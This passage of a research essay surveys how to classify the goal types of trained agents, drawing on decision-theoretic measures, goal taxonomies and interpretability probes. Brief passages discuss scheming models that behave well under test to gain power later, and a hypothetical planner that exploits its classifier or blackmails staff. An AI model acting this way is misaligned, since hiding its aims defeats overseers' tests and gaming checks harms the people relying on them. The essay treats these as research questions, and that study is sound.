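r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e₁(c) + e₂(a).

Here h(c) is the goal in that situation, f(a) is the outcome of the action, and the first term penalises the distance between them. Of the other two terms, one depends only on the situation and the other only on the action. If every reward can take this form, even "move right" must contain a goal.

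The corridor shows how little this establishes. Let a be 1 for a step right, 0 for standing still and −1 for a step left, and let the reward be a itself. One way to rewrite it is

a = −(½ − a)² + a² + ¼.

The hidden goal is now to move half a cell per step, which the agent can't do. Standing still and stepping right are equally far from this goal, so the distance term favours neither, and the agent steps right only because of the a² term. Another rewriting, a = −(1 − a/2)² + a²/4 + 1, puts the goal at two cells per step. A formula of this kind always has a target, but the target need not be unique, and the agent wouldn't necessarily stop there.

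Reinforcement learning can produce agents that finish things if their designers build that in. In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) studied the desire for a particular piece of information. One of their five properties is "cessation when satisfied", meaning that the desire ends once the agent has the information. They built this into a simple agent in a grid without episodes, and the agent also learned to seek out places that made it curious again. They compare this to a reader who finishes a novel and goes straight back to the bookshop. Finishing each novel is an achievement goal, but the reading as a whole has no end.

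### Adding more types

Another response to behaviour that doesn't fit is to add categories. Agent programmers had already found three or four types too few for declared goals. In 2010, Winikoff, Dastani and van Riemsdijk gave the example of a personal assistant program that books a meeting, in *A unified interaction-aware goal framework*. Getting the meeting into everyone's diary is an achievement goal. But diaries change, so the program must also keep the participants available until the meeting takes place, and find a new time if somebody important drops out. They called this combination "achieve and maintain".

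A year later, *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) generalised the idea by letting a condition φ apply to different parts of a run, with events τ and τ′ marking where each part starts and ends.

| When φ has to be true | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | □φ | A vegetarian never eats meat |
| From the start until τ | φ U τ | Nobody books travel until the budget is approved |
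| From τ onwards | ◇(τ ∧ □φ) | A smoker quits and never smokes again |
| Once, from τ until τ′ | ◇(τ ∧ (φ U τ′)) | Participants stay available from booking to meeting |
| Every time τ happens, until τ′ | □(τ → (φ U τ′)) | Whenever the money runs out, nobody books travel until there is a new budget |

A program can carry out all of these with the two basic types. For the third pattern, it first adopts an achievement goal to make τ and φ true together. Once both are true, it replaces that goal with a maintenance goal for φ.

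These richer types would be useful for describing trained policies because each leads to testable predictions. Suppose a policy's goal seems to be to reach the lamp and stay there until a bell rings. The policy should return if the experimenter pushes it away before the bell, but it has no reason to return if pushed away afterwards. We would not expect both results from an achievement goal or a plain maintenance goal.

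These patterns don't cover the behaviours that caused the difficulty. In every pattern, φ and τ are conditions that are either true or false in a single state, so none of the patterns can express "further right" or "as many keys as possible". The KAOS Achieve goal "whenever there is a key, eventually collect it" comes closer, because it describes an agent that is never finished while keys keep appearing. But it doesn't explain why the agent collects surplus keys before opening a chest, since an agent that opened the chest first could also satisfy it. To explain that, the description needs a ranking like the ones Brown and Young measured.

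### The price of a broader definition

Dastani and colleagues treat a goal type as a property that picks out a set of runs, and they admit only certain patterns. If any set of runs could count as a goal, every policy would have one, and the label would not help us predict its behaviour. Suppose an observer watches a policy produce one run and concludes that its goal is some set containing that run. For any other run, exactly half of those sets also contain it. The observer therefore has no more reason to expect the policy to return after a push than to stay where it lands.

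Langosco and colleagues used a method that puts a number on this cost. To decide whether a run is goal-directed, they compared two explanations for it. One is that the policy is pursuing some reward R from a list, and the other is that it is an arbitrary rule with no goal. The probability of the run τ under the first explanation is

p(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R),

where η(R) is the weight given to each reward before anyone sees the run, and the weights add up to 1. They tested the method on runs in a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a run to the wrong square was goal-directed, and only 0.07 for a policy that behaved randomly once it had left its memorised route.

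The weights have to add up to 1, so every reward added to the list takes weight from the others. If a list of 50 equally weighted rewards grows to 5,000 and none of the new ones explains the run, the run becomes 100 times less probable under the goal explanation. If the list included a reward for every conceivable run, the goal explanation would be no better than the explanation without goals.

In the grid, each reward on the list was for being in one particular square, so the method could not have identified "move right" as a goal. Adding a few rewards for directions, or for amounts of something, would take very little weight from the others. A label such as "maximises keys" would also be worth using if it led to correct predictions, for instance that an agent already holding ten keys will still go out of its way for another.

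## Do trained networks have distinct goals to classify?

An experimenter who tries to classify a policy's goal assumes that the policy has one. Some critics doubt this, and others doubt that there is an objective answer to whether a policy has a goal.

### Responses triggered by context

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed as an account of human values, holds that values are influences on decisions, each active only in certain contexts. A short summary from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time the person acquires many such influences, called "shards", for different kinds of situations.

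Training by REINFORCE is similar, because each update makes an action more likely in response to a particular observation. A policy in the corridor could learn to step right when the lamp is ahead and to stand still when the lamp is beside it, without a single goal producing both responses. Filan (2023) interviewed Pope about what the theory means for AI and asked whether superhuman AI would coherently optimise something or be "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

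Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. In a clean system, one part stores the goal and another works out how to achieve it, so changing the stored goal would redirect the whole system. In a messy system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, and the system's aims are hard to separate from its skills. Carlsmith regards the distinction as a matter of degree. People, for example, can plan their way through an unfamiliar task, but they also grab a cookie because they happen to walk past the jar.

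Messiness makes some of the earlier controls harder to interpret. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities, while Fred is indifferent to animals and enjoys the work. Bob will probably do the job worse, because his compassion interferes with it. An experimenter who checks whether a delivery robot can drive onto a rug is treating that ability as separate from the robot's tendency to stay off. In a messy system, being bad at driving on rugs may be part of what keeps the robot off them.

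Despite this objection, an observer can still classify a policy if its responses form a pattern that predicts new ones. Suppose the policy returns to the lamp from cells it has never visited, after new kinds of push, and by a new route when something blocks the old one. "Stays at the lamp" predicts all of these results, whereas a list of separate responses needs a new entry for each. If the policy returns only when it can see the lamp, "stays at the lamp while the lamp is visible" is still a useful description. But if it returns only in situations that closely resemble its training, the list is the better description, and the observer should answer "none of these".

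How often that will happen is uncertain. Carlsmith argues that varied tasks favour explicit reasoning about how to reach a goal, while speed in a narrow setting favours local heuristics. For example, a bond trader's instincts may work better than careful reasoning for bonds but fail badly for cryptocurrency. If so, the objection should be stronger for a policy trained in one small maze than for an agent that handles many kinds of work. Still, Carlsmith expects even somewhat superhuman systems to remain partly messy. He warns that anyone sorting models into a taxonomy of goals should also ask whether any of its classes fits, even roughly.

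### Does the word "goal" add anything?

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue against what they call goal realism, the view that a system's goals are more fundamental than its behaviour and explain it. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals is only a way to categorise patterns of behaviour. On this view, a network learns heuristics for different contexts, which people may or may not choose to sum up as a goal, and there is no further fact about which goal the network really has.

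Their main target is an argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. According to that argument, training will probably produce a schemer because so many different goals would motivate scheming. Belrose later called the attack on goal realism "an argument in the alternative", meant for readers who still accept this kind of counting after the essay's other criticisms. The examples in that attack are still relevant to classifying goals.

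One example is an imaginary program that plans operations in a hospital. A language model proposes several plans, a classifier estimates how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the program picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Its code contains what looks like an avoidance goal. Yet Belrose and Pope expect that if the program could choose among an enormous number of plans, it would pick ones that exploit the classifier's weaknesses, such as having the staff clean the room constantly and never operate, rather than ingenious ways of preventing lawsuits, such as blackmailing the administrator into cancelling all surgery. On this account, even an explicit objective inside a system can be a poor guide to what the system does.

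The philosopher Jerry Fodor gives another example. A frog that snaps at a fly may be aiming at flies or at small black dots, and natural selection can't favour one aim over the other where nearly all small black dots are flies. Belrose and Pope follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in replying that the frog has no inner goal precise enough to distinguish flies from small black dots.

They may be right that nothing settles every question of this kind, but an experimenter can settle some by dangling a black bead in front of the frog. If the frog snaps at it, "snaps at small dark things" was the better prediction, whatever is going on in the frog's head. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test when they moved the coin in CoinRun. Their result is also a problem for Belrose and Pope's claim that reductionism makes an AI's goals easy to predict from the behaviour its training data illustrates,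 because the training levels illustrated "go to the coin" and "go right" equally well. Belrose and Pope do list as an open question which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations, and this is the question an observer tries to answer by classifying goals.

The objection that goals add nothing to a description of behaviour also has a more general answer. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks up each position in an enormous table. They play identically until the rules change so that three in a row loses. The first program plays the new game perfectly, while the second makes the same moves as before and loses to any competent opponent. A complete record of their earlier games would not distinguish the two programs, so saying that the first is trying to win adds a prediction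 about how it would play if the rules changed.

A reductionist can accept this reply because the prediction is still about behaviour. A traffic jam is nothing more than the cars in it, but drivers still benefit from knowing where the jams are. An observer does not need to settle the dispute over realism to ask whether a policy will return after the next push.

### The mouse with no cheese

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a system fits the formal model the observer applied.

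Part of Rajcic and Søgaard's case is what they call the granularity problem. Suppose a mouse runs to a piece of cheese. It may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that will relieve its hunger, and it may want to eat the cheese now or only to secure it for later. In general, if the propositions p₁, …, pₙ describe one goal, adding a proposition pₙ₊₁ describes a more specific one. They ask how an observer could tell which of the two goals a system is directed towards.

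For any pair, the experimenter can create a situation in which p₁ to pₙ are true and pₙ₊₁ is false, for instance by swapping the cheese for another piece. But there is always another proposition to add, so no series of experiments will identify the goal exactly. An observer who only wants to know the goal's type can ignore many of these distinctions, since a mouse that guards one piece of cheese and a mouse that guards any cheese both have maintenance goals.

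Some of the additions change the goal's type. "Stay at the lamp" and "stay at the lamp until the twenty-first push" predict the same response to each of the first twenty pushes, but the second is a maintenance goal only until that push. After twenty pushes, the only reasons to prefer the first are that it is simpler and that nothing in the policy's training suggests the extra clause. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the observer adds this judgement to the data.

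*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a goal predicts its actions. Rajcic and Søgaard challenge this measure with the example of a mouse wandering at random through a grid that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for finding cheese, because none leads to any, so random wandering is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They conclude that, without further qualification, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards whatever it can't influence.

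MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure is zero in such cases. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this, but point out that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this grid, so all mice come out as equally directed towards cheese. That would be a serious flaw in a test for desire, but MacDermott and colleagues say the score measures how much evidence the chosen variables provide, and that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. A grid without cheese provides no evidence either way, so finding out whether the mouse wants cheese requires adding some. Similarly, leaving an agent at the lamp doesn't show whether it is finished or staying.

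Other agents create a harder problem. Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse, so each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Working out what each mouse would do if it were pursuing the cheese soon takes too much computation. An experimenter who pushes a single agent around a simulator can avoid this problem, but it would arise in systems such as ChatDev, where several language-model agents respond to one another.

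Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating such measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state the assumptions explicitly and use the measures only in suitable settings. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations with several agents, which doesn't require assuming that any agent has a goal inside it.

### The intentional stance

These objections most weaken the claim that a network contains a goal of a certain type. An observer who only attributes a goal to the network claims less. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. It means treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what such an agent would do. An observer can instead predict the system's behavior from the laws of physics (the physical stance) or from how it was built to work (the design stance).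 Dennett thinks the intentional stance is justified when it is useful for prediction, so he doesn't require the stored attitude that van Riemsdijk and colleagues included in their 2008 definition of a goal.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses some of Dennett's examples to compare describing a system by its goal with describing it by its mechanism. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, and saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. The network that picks moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat, the textbook example of a maintenance goal, is a borderline case. "If the room is colder than the setting, start heating"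 and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple, so attributing a goal to the thermostat gains the observer very little.

Dennett's approach needs some way to rule out trivial attributions of goals. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) note in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a broken thermostat stuck on 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude these cases, the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, and Abel and colleagues argue that the choice of principle is arbitrary. They mention predictive power as one candidate but leave open whether it can be defended.

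The measure from MacDermott and colleagues puts Dennett's idea into numbers. The observer proposes a utility function U, which gives a numerical value to each outcome, and calculates how an agent would behave if it pursued U with a given degree of competence. When there is one decision to make, this agent chooses action a in situation s with probability

π_β(a | s) = exp(β · E[U | a, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | a′, s]),

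where E[U | a, s] is the expected utility of the action and the sum covers all the available actions a′. The number β represents competence. At zero the agent acts at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. For a choice among n actions, the score of a policy is

max over β of the average of [log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)].

This measure is how accurately the goal predicts the policy's choices, minus the accuracy of random guessing. For a series of decisions, it is the sum of these differences.

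In their example, the cheese is to the left or right of a mouse, which goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese direction a probability of 0.8, and the average natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's choice is −0.50. A guess of one half gives −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19, and a mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69. If the mouse goes to the cheese 16 times out of 20, its choices are about 47 times as probable under the 0.8 prediction as under chance.

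A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues think this is reasonable, since such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, but they also suggest a version that gives this mouse a negative score. Anyone sorting goals into types would need that version, or the sign of β, to distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it.

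MacDermott and colleagues used a small grid to test how the score changes as a goal gets broader. The agent had to cross from one corner to another without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. The researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four squares in each of two directions. An optimal policy's score for the true reward fell, because a policy is more likely to reach an easier goal by luck. They also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the policy, and the policy's score for that function stayed high. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal of only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did.

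The score also depends on which variables the goal is defined over. Any policy that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as the agent's position. This also rules out the stuck thermostat's goal of producing its own output. But a goal over positions alone can't express "reach the lamp once", for the same reason that a reward over eleven cells couldn't.

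### Agents and devices

MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with random behaviour. Orseau and colleagues use a stronger rival, a "device" that responds mechanically to its inputs. If both explanations start out equally likely, the probability that a system is an agent, given its behaviour, is

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over a list of goals, as in Langosco and colleagues' method. M_d is the same average over mechanical rules. Both allow for mistakes. In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each goal was to reach one of the balloons, and each rule chose the next move based on the previous move and what was directly in front of the triangle.

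When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the figures from Orseau and colleagues favour the agent explanation by about 940 to 1. They overwhelmingly favour a device when it ran in circles, and also favour a device when it followed the walls, turning whenever it met one. Orseau and colleagues remark that the wall-following stops looking like agency once this simple rule is available, though an observer might be tempted to say that the triangle wants to avoid walls.

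That conclusion is stronger than the calculation supports. The list of possible goals included only reaching each of the four balloons, not avoiding walls. The calculation therefore shows only that a turning rule explains the path better than a goal of reaching a balloon does. An avoidance goal might have explained the path about as well as the rule, and the result could then have been as close as it is for the thermostat.

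Another path shows how much the result depends on the list. The triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. If an agent can have only one goal throughout, this path favours the device explanation by about a trillion to 1. If an agent can occasionally switch goals, the same path favours the agent explanation by about 700 trillion to 1.

### Twenty pushes

We can use the same arithmetic to calculate how probable it is that a goal is of a given type. Suppose an experimenter pushes a policy away from the lamp 20 times, and it returns before the deadline 17 times. Suppose a maintenance goal predicts a return with probability 0.9, allowing for occasional mistakes, while a rival explanation predicts 0.5. The probability of these results is 0.9¹⁷ × 0.1³ under maintenance and 0.5²⁰ under the rival, a ratio of about 175 to 1 in favour of maintenance. If both explanations were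 equally likely at the start, the probability of maintenance is now 175/176, or 99.4 per cent. Someone who initially thought the rival a hundred times more likely would now only slightly favour maintenance.

This looks decisive, but 0.5 is an easy rival to beat. The table shows how the same 17 returns compare with others.

| Chance of return the rival predicts | Possible rival | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
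| 0.5 | Wanders, and often finds the lamp in time | 175 to 1 for maintenance |
| 0.7 | Drifts towards bright places | 2.7 to 1 for maintenance |
| 0.85 | None in particular; chosen to fit the results | 1.3 to 1 for the rival |
| 0.9 | Goes to the lamp whenever it is elsewhere | Even |

The third row shows why observers should fix their predictions before the test, since anyone can choose 0.85 after seeing 17 returns out of 20. Observers can get the maintenance figure fairly by measuring how often the policy reaches the lamp in time during ordinary episodes that start equally far away. The last row is the policy without memory, which observers can't distinguish from a maintainer with any number of ordinary pushes.

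The total also hides which pushes the policy failed to recover from. Suppose the rival is a habit of walking right in the cells before the lamp, left over from training. It predicts a return with probability 0.9 after a push to the left, but only 0.1 after a push to the right. Three different experiments could all produce 17 returns out of 20:

- All 20 pushes are to the left. Both explanations predict the same results, so the evidence is even.
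- Ten pushes are to the left, with 9 returns, and ten are to the right, with 8 returns. The evidence favours maintenance by about 530,000 to 1.
- Seventeen pushes are to the left, with 17 returns, and three are to the right, with none. The evidence favours the habit by 729 to 1.

These calculations treat every push as an independent test. If the policy and the simulator are both deterministic, 20 identical pushes produce the same result and should count as one test.

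Odds also compare only the explanations being considered, and the winner may still fit badly. Suppose maintenance means returning after 90 per cent of pushes, and the only rival is a policy that has finished with the lamp and returns by accident after 10 per cent. If the policy returns after 12 of 20 pushes, the odds favour maintenance by 6,561 to 1. Yet a policy that returned 90 per cent of the time would return 12 times or fewer in only about one test in 2,400, so neither explanation fits well. Similarly, when Orseau and colleagues' triangle moved at random, the device explanation won with a probability of 0.92, although neither explanation predicted the triangle's moves well. The observer therefore needs to check how well the winning explanation fits before using its label.

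Two observers who agree on the explanations, their starting odds and the pushes will calculate the same result. This falls short of the objectivity that Rajcic and Søgaard say is impossible, but it lets others check the verdict and add a rival explanation that the first observer overlooked.

### What the defence gives up

On this defence, "maintenance" describes what a policy will probably do when disturbed, and need not refer to anything inside the network. One network might compare its position with a stored target, another might head for any lamp it detects, and a third might combine a dozen separate habits. If they respond alike to every disturbance the observer cares about, they get the same label.

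Animals may be similar. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues of the brains of mice carrying out a task. They interpret it as showing that the mice represented their progress through the task and didn't need an explicit representation of the goal to reach it. An observer could predict a mouse's movements well by assuming it was trying to reach the reward, even if no group of cells represented that goal.

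The label also depends on the test conditions. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in a first move that leads them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that understanding the algorithm inside a network might reveal which variables its goal concerns and give a result that is more reliable in new conditions, though they considered such methods immature in 2024.

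Classifying a policy without making claims about its internals matters most when the policy may have a reason to behave well during the test. Carlsmith points out that calling a model a schemer attributes explicit long-term calculations to it, which is a much stronger claim than saying that it reliably gets reward. A model that has learned to be helpful and a model that helps people because it expects to gain power that way could respond identically to every disturbance an observer tries. They would get the same label until the second model calculated that helping would no longer gain it power.

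## Can a network's internals show what type of goal it has?

Two policies can respond alike to every disturbance an observer tries and still compute their actions differently. Researchers can record a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each action, and change them while it runs. These methods might settle cases that behaviour leaves open, such as whether an agent standing at the lamp had the goal of reaching it or has the goal of staying there.

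If a network has no memory and reaching the lamp leaves no visible trace, an observer can rule out the goal "reach the lamp once" from the network's design alone. If the network has memory, the observer has to look at its activations to tell whether it has that goal.

### What to look for

An achievement goal needs a signal that changes when the agent succeeds and stays changed, to do the job of a program's drop condition. A network with a maintenance goal would probably represent the distance from a set point, like the error r − x in the heater's formula. A network with an avoidance goal would probably represent the forbidden region in a way that changes the agent's actions near it.

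| Goal type | Signal | How the signal should behave | An edit and its expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Success has occurred | Changes on arrival and stays changed after a push | Switch it on early, and the agent stops short of the lamp |
| Maintenance | Distance from the set point | Grows after each push and shrinks as the agent returns | Falsify it at the lamp, and the agent walks off to correct an error that doesn't exist |
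| Avoidance | Location of the forbidden region | Marks the region and affects actions nearby | Move the mark onto the agent's path, and the agent goes round an empty spot |

These signals are easy to confuse. A detector for being at the lamp and a record of having reached it switch on at the same moment. They can be told apart only by pushing the agent away from the lamp, because the detector then switches off while the record stays on. An agent that goes to the lamp only once also needs a distance signal to get there, so such a signal is evidence of a maintenance goal only if it still controls the agent's actions after the agent first reaches the lamp.

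### Reading a signal and using it

Researchers usually search for such signals with a probe, a small model that learns to predict some property from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. To build one for distance, an experimenter records the activations at thousands of moments, labels each moment with the distance at that point, and adjusts the probe's weights until its predictions are close to the true distances. The experimenter then tests the probe on new runs.

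An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Suppose a policy always moves right, whatever its input. The input image shows both the agent and the lamp, and the early layers may keep enough of the image for a probe to recover the distance between them, although the distance never affects an action. A large probe may also compute the distance itself. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation in several fields, distinguishes between a state that has useful information, one that has it in a usable format, and one that the system uses. A probe can't establish that the system uses a state.

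To test whether the network uses a signal, the experimenter pauses its calculation partway, changes some activations, and lets the remaining layers finish. The experimenter can set activations to zero, add a vector (a list of numbers) to them, or replace them with activations from another run, which is called activation patching. If the action changes as expected from what the signal is thought to represent, the network probably uses the signal. Two controls are important. A random change of the same size should have less effect, and patching in activations from a run where the property is the same should have almost none.

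### Eleven channels for the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) applied these methods to a network from Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments. When the cheese was outside the 5 × 5 region used in training, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two places divide. Always guessing that the network would go to the cheese would have been right in 71.4 per cent of them, while a prediction based on three distances was right in 82.4 per cent. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the network's choice even after they allowed for the length of the route. They conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context, and that seeing cheese nearby activates one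 of them.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, of 16 × 16 numbers each. Eleven of these channels had high values at the cheese's location. To find out whether the network used them, Mini and colleagues replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The most likely action at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

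They could also steer the agent by hand. Raising one of 32,768 activations often sent it towards the matching part of the maze. They measured their control by the average probability of each move on the direct path to the target square. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese in the target square worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

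In another experiment, Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the network's activations with cheese in a maze minus its activations without it. Subtracting this vector made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner had an effect only when added. If these vectors controlled how strongly the network pursued each goal, we would expect both adding and subtracting them to change the agent's behavior. They found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network.

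Many of these edits thus resemble moving or removing the cheese, which an experimenter can do without opening the network. They help identify what the agent heads for, but the experiments measure control only up to the target square, so they can't show what the agent does after it arrives. The same edits could be used to test whether the agent stops there, because with no real cheese at the target, arriving would not end the episode. The network also has an action that does nothing, but it has no memory, so if the agent stood still, the reason could not be that it remembered arriving.

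### Changing the goals of a toy agent

A researcher later tried to find and change the goals of an agent whose network could look back at past observations. The network was a transformer, the kind behind most language models, with about 5 million weights. The researcher trained it for a billion steps to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The game gives a reward the first time the player completes each of many tasks, such as making a torch, so keeping track of what it had already done could help the agent.

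The researcher trained linear probes to predict the next task the agent would complete, the next items it would gather and craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on only the raw observation, since the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the next step obvious. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

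The researcher concluded that the agent doesn't seem to represent its goals explicitly. The failed edits are better evidence for this than the comparison between probes, because a network could store its next target even when an observer could guess that target from the screen. Linear probes could also have missed a goal that the network represents nonlinearly.

Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further on a single reward, such as one for killing cows or gathering coal, with a penalty for changing the weights too much. Copying only the most-changed weights, between 500 and 50,000 of them, back into the original agent was enough to make it perform as well as the retrained copy. When the researcher transplanted the weights for two tasks at once, the agent mostly pursued both. But the researcher found no sign of a general mechanism that could be directed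 toward any goal, and compares the transplanted weights to reflexes, which respond to particular situations without long-term planning.

These transplants may have changed the type of goal as well as its content. The ordinary game rewards only the first torch, but the new reward apparently applied to every torch. To isolate the type of goal, an experimenter could retrain one copy of the agent with a reward for the first torch in each episode and another with a reward for every torch, then compare which weights changed. If a small set of weights determines whether the agent stops after one torch, transplanting those weights should change when it stops.

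### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that carries activations forward from one step to the next. They trained probes on its activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if at all. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the observation, unlike in Craftax. The decoded plans also became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before acting.

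The researchers then built levels with a short and a long solution, and added the probes' vectors to the activations to make the agent choose the long one. When they edited the last of the network's three layers, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 per cent of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. With random vectors, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent. (The 27.8 is an average over results that varied widely from one random vector to the next.)

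Part of this edit marked the squares on the short route as "never", meaning that the agent would not step there again, and the agent then usually stayed off them. The "never" label applies to every square that the agent has no further need to visit, so although it looks like an avoidance goal, it doesn't distinguish a rug that a robot avoids from one that is out of its way.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a similar network builds its plans. They could read future moves directly from individual channels. In one channel, for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will go right. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. When the researchers erased what 59 such channels had stored from the previous step, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6 per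 cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to 37 other channels.

Their results also show how a probe can mislead. When they edited the agent's movements through a probe, the agent took the intended action in 20.7 per cent of cases, compared with 53.2 per cent when they edited the movement channels directly. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan.

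Two of the signals resemble entries in the table. Negative values at obstacles keep a planned path from running through them, and other negative signals stop the path at a target. But the agent can't enter a wall, so marking walls may reflect what it can do rather than what it avoids. The signal at a target is there before any box arrives, so it can't be a record of success.

Internal evidence can still correct a mistaken reading of behaviour. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that such a network sometimes paces in cycles at the start of a level. They show that training encourages this pacing, which gives the network extra time to compute its plan. An observer who saw only the behaviour might think the network has a goal of returning to the same squares.

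An experiment on goal type could use the same channels. After the agent pushes a box onto its target, the experimenter could move it off while other boxes are still off their targets. If a path for that box reappears immediately, the network is responding to the board. If none appears, its memory may still record the box as finished. But a level is solved only when all the boxes are in place, so a new path could just be a means to solving the level.

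### A language model's map

Arghal and colleagues also probed the internals of the GPT-OSS-20B agent that tended to go for a useless key. The agent saw the whole grid as text and reasoned in writing before each move. They used probes to classify each cell as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. In 11 × 11 grids, a small neural network classified 75.7 per cent of cells correctly, but a linear probe classified only 39.1 per cent correctly. The decoded locations of the agent and the goal were blurred, usually by only a square or two.

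A decoded map could help distinguish an agent that lacks a goal from one that has a goal but is lost. Arghal and colleagues found that, on average across grid sizes, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right according to the decoded map. They attribute many of the agent's mistakes to an inaccurate picture of the grid. Some of these moves probably fitted the map by chance, since two of the four possible moves are often optimal in an open grid. The agent's moves also generally fitted the real grid better than the decoded one, so the map is at best an imperfect copy of whatever guides the agent.

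They also trained probes for the distance to the goal square, the closest thing in this study to an error signal. The predictions were off by about three steps on average and accounted for less than half of the variation in distance. As with the lamp, even a perfect prediction would not by itself indicate a maintenance goal.

The interventions mostly failed. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere and a different move was correct. Replacing them in one layer at a time didn't change the agent's move in any of 456 attempts, even at points in the text where the probes had worked. Replacing them in every layer did change the move, but doing this for the text of the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid. The experiments therefore don't show that the agent uses the particular signals the probes read.

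None of these probes had a category for keys. An experimenter could check whether the probe for the goal's location also responds to the key's square, which would suggest that the model represents the key as something like a goal. It may be possible to test the type of that goal without a probe, by changing the prompt. In the grids with keys, the prompt states whether the agent is already carrying one, and the experimenter could change this line to "yes" while leaving the key in the grid. An agent that only needs to obtain a key once should then ignore the one in the grid.

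### Signals of completion and progress

Language-model agents would benefit from a reliable completion signal. Chen, Fang and colleagues (*Done, But Not Sure*, 2026) tested 20 models on tasks in simulated houses, such as turning on a lamp. The agents saw only first-person images, received no confirmation that an action had worked, and had to finish by reporting the state of the task. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, each ended about 40 per cent of episodes with the house in the required state. Doubao also reported correctly in 37.1 per cent of all episodes, but InternVL did so in only 17.4 per cent, often because it ran out of steps without reporting.

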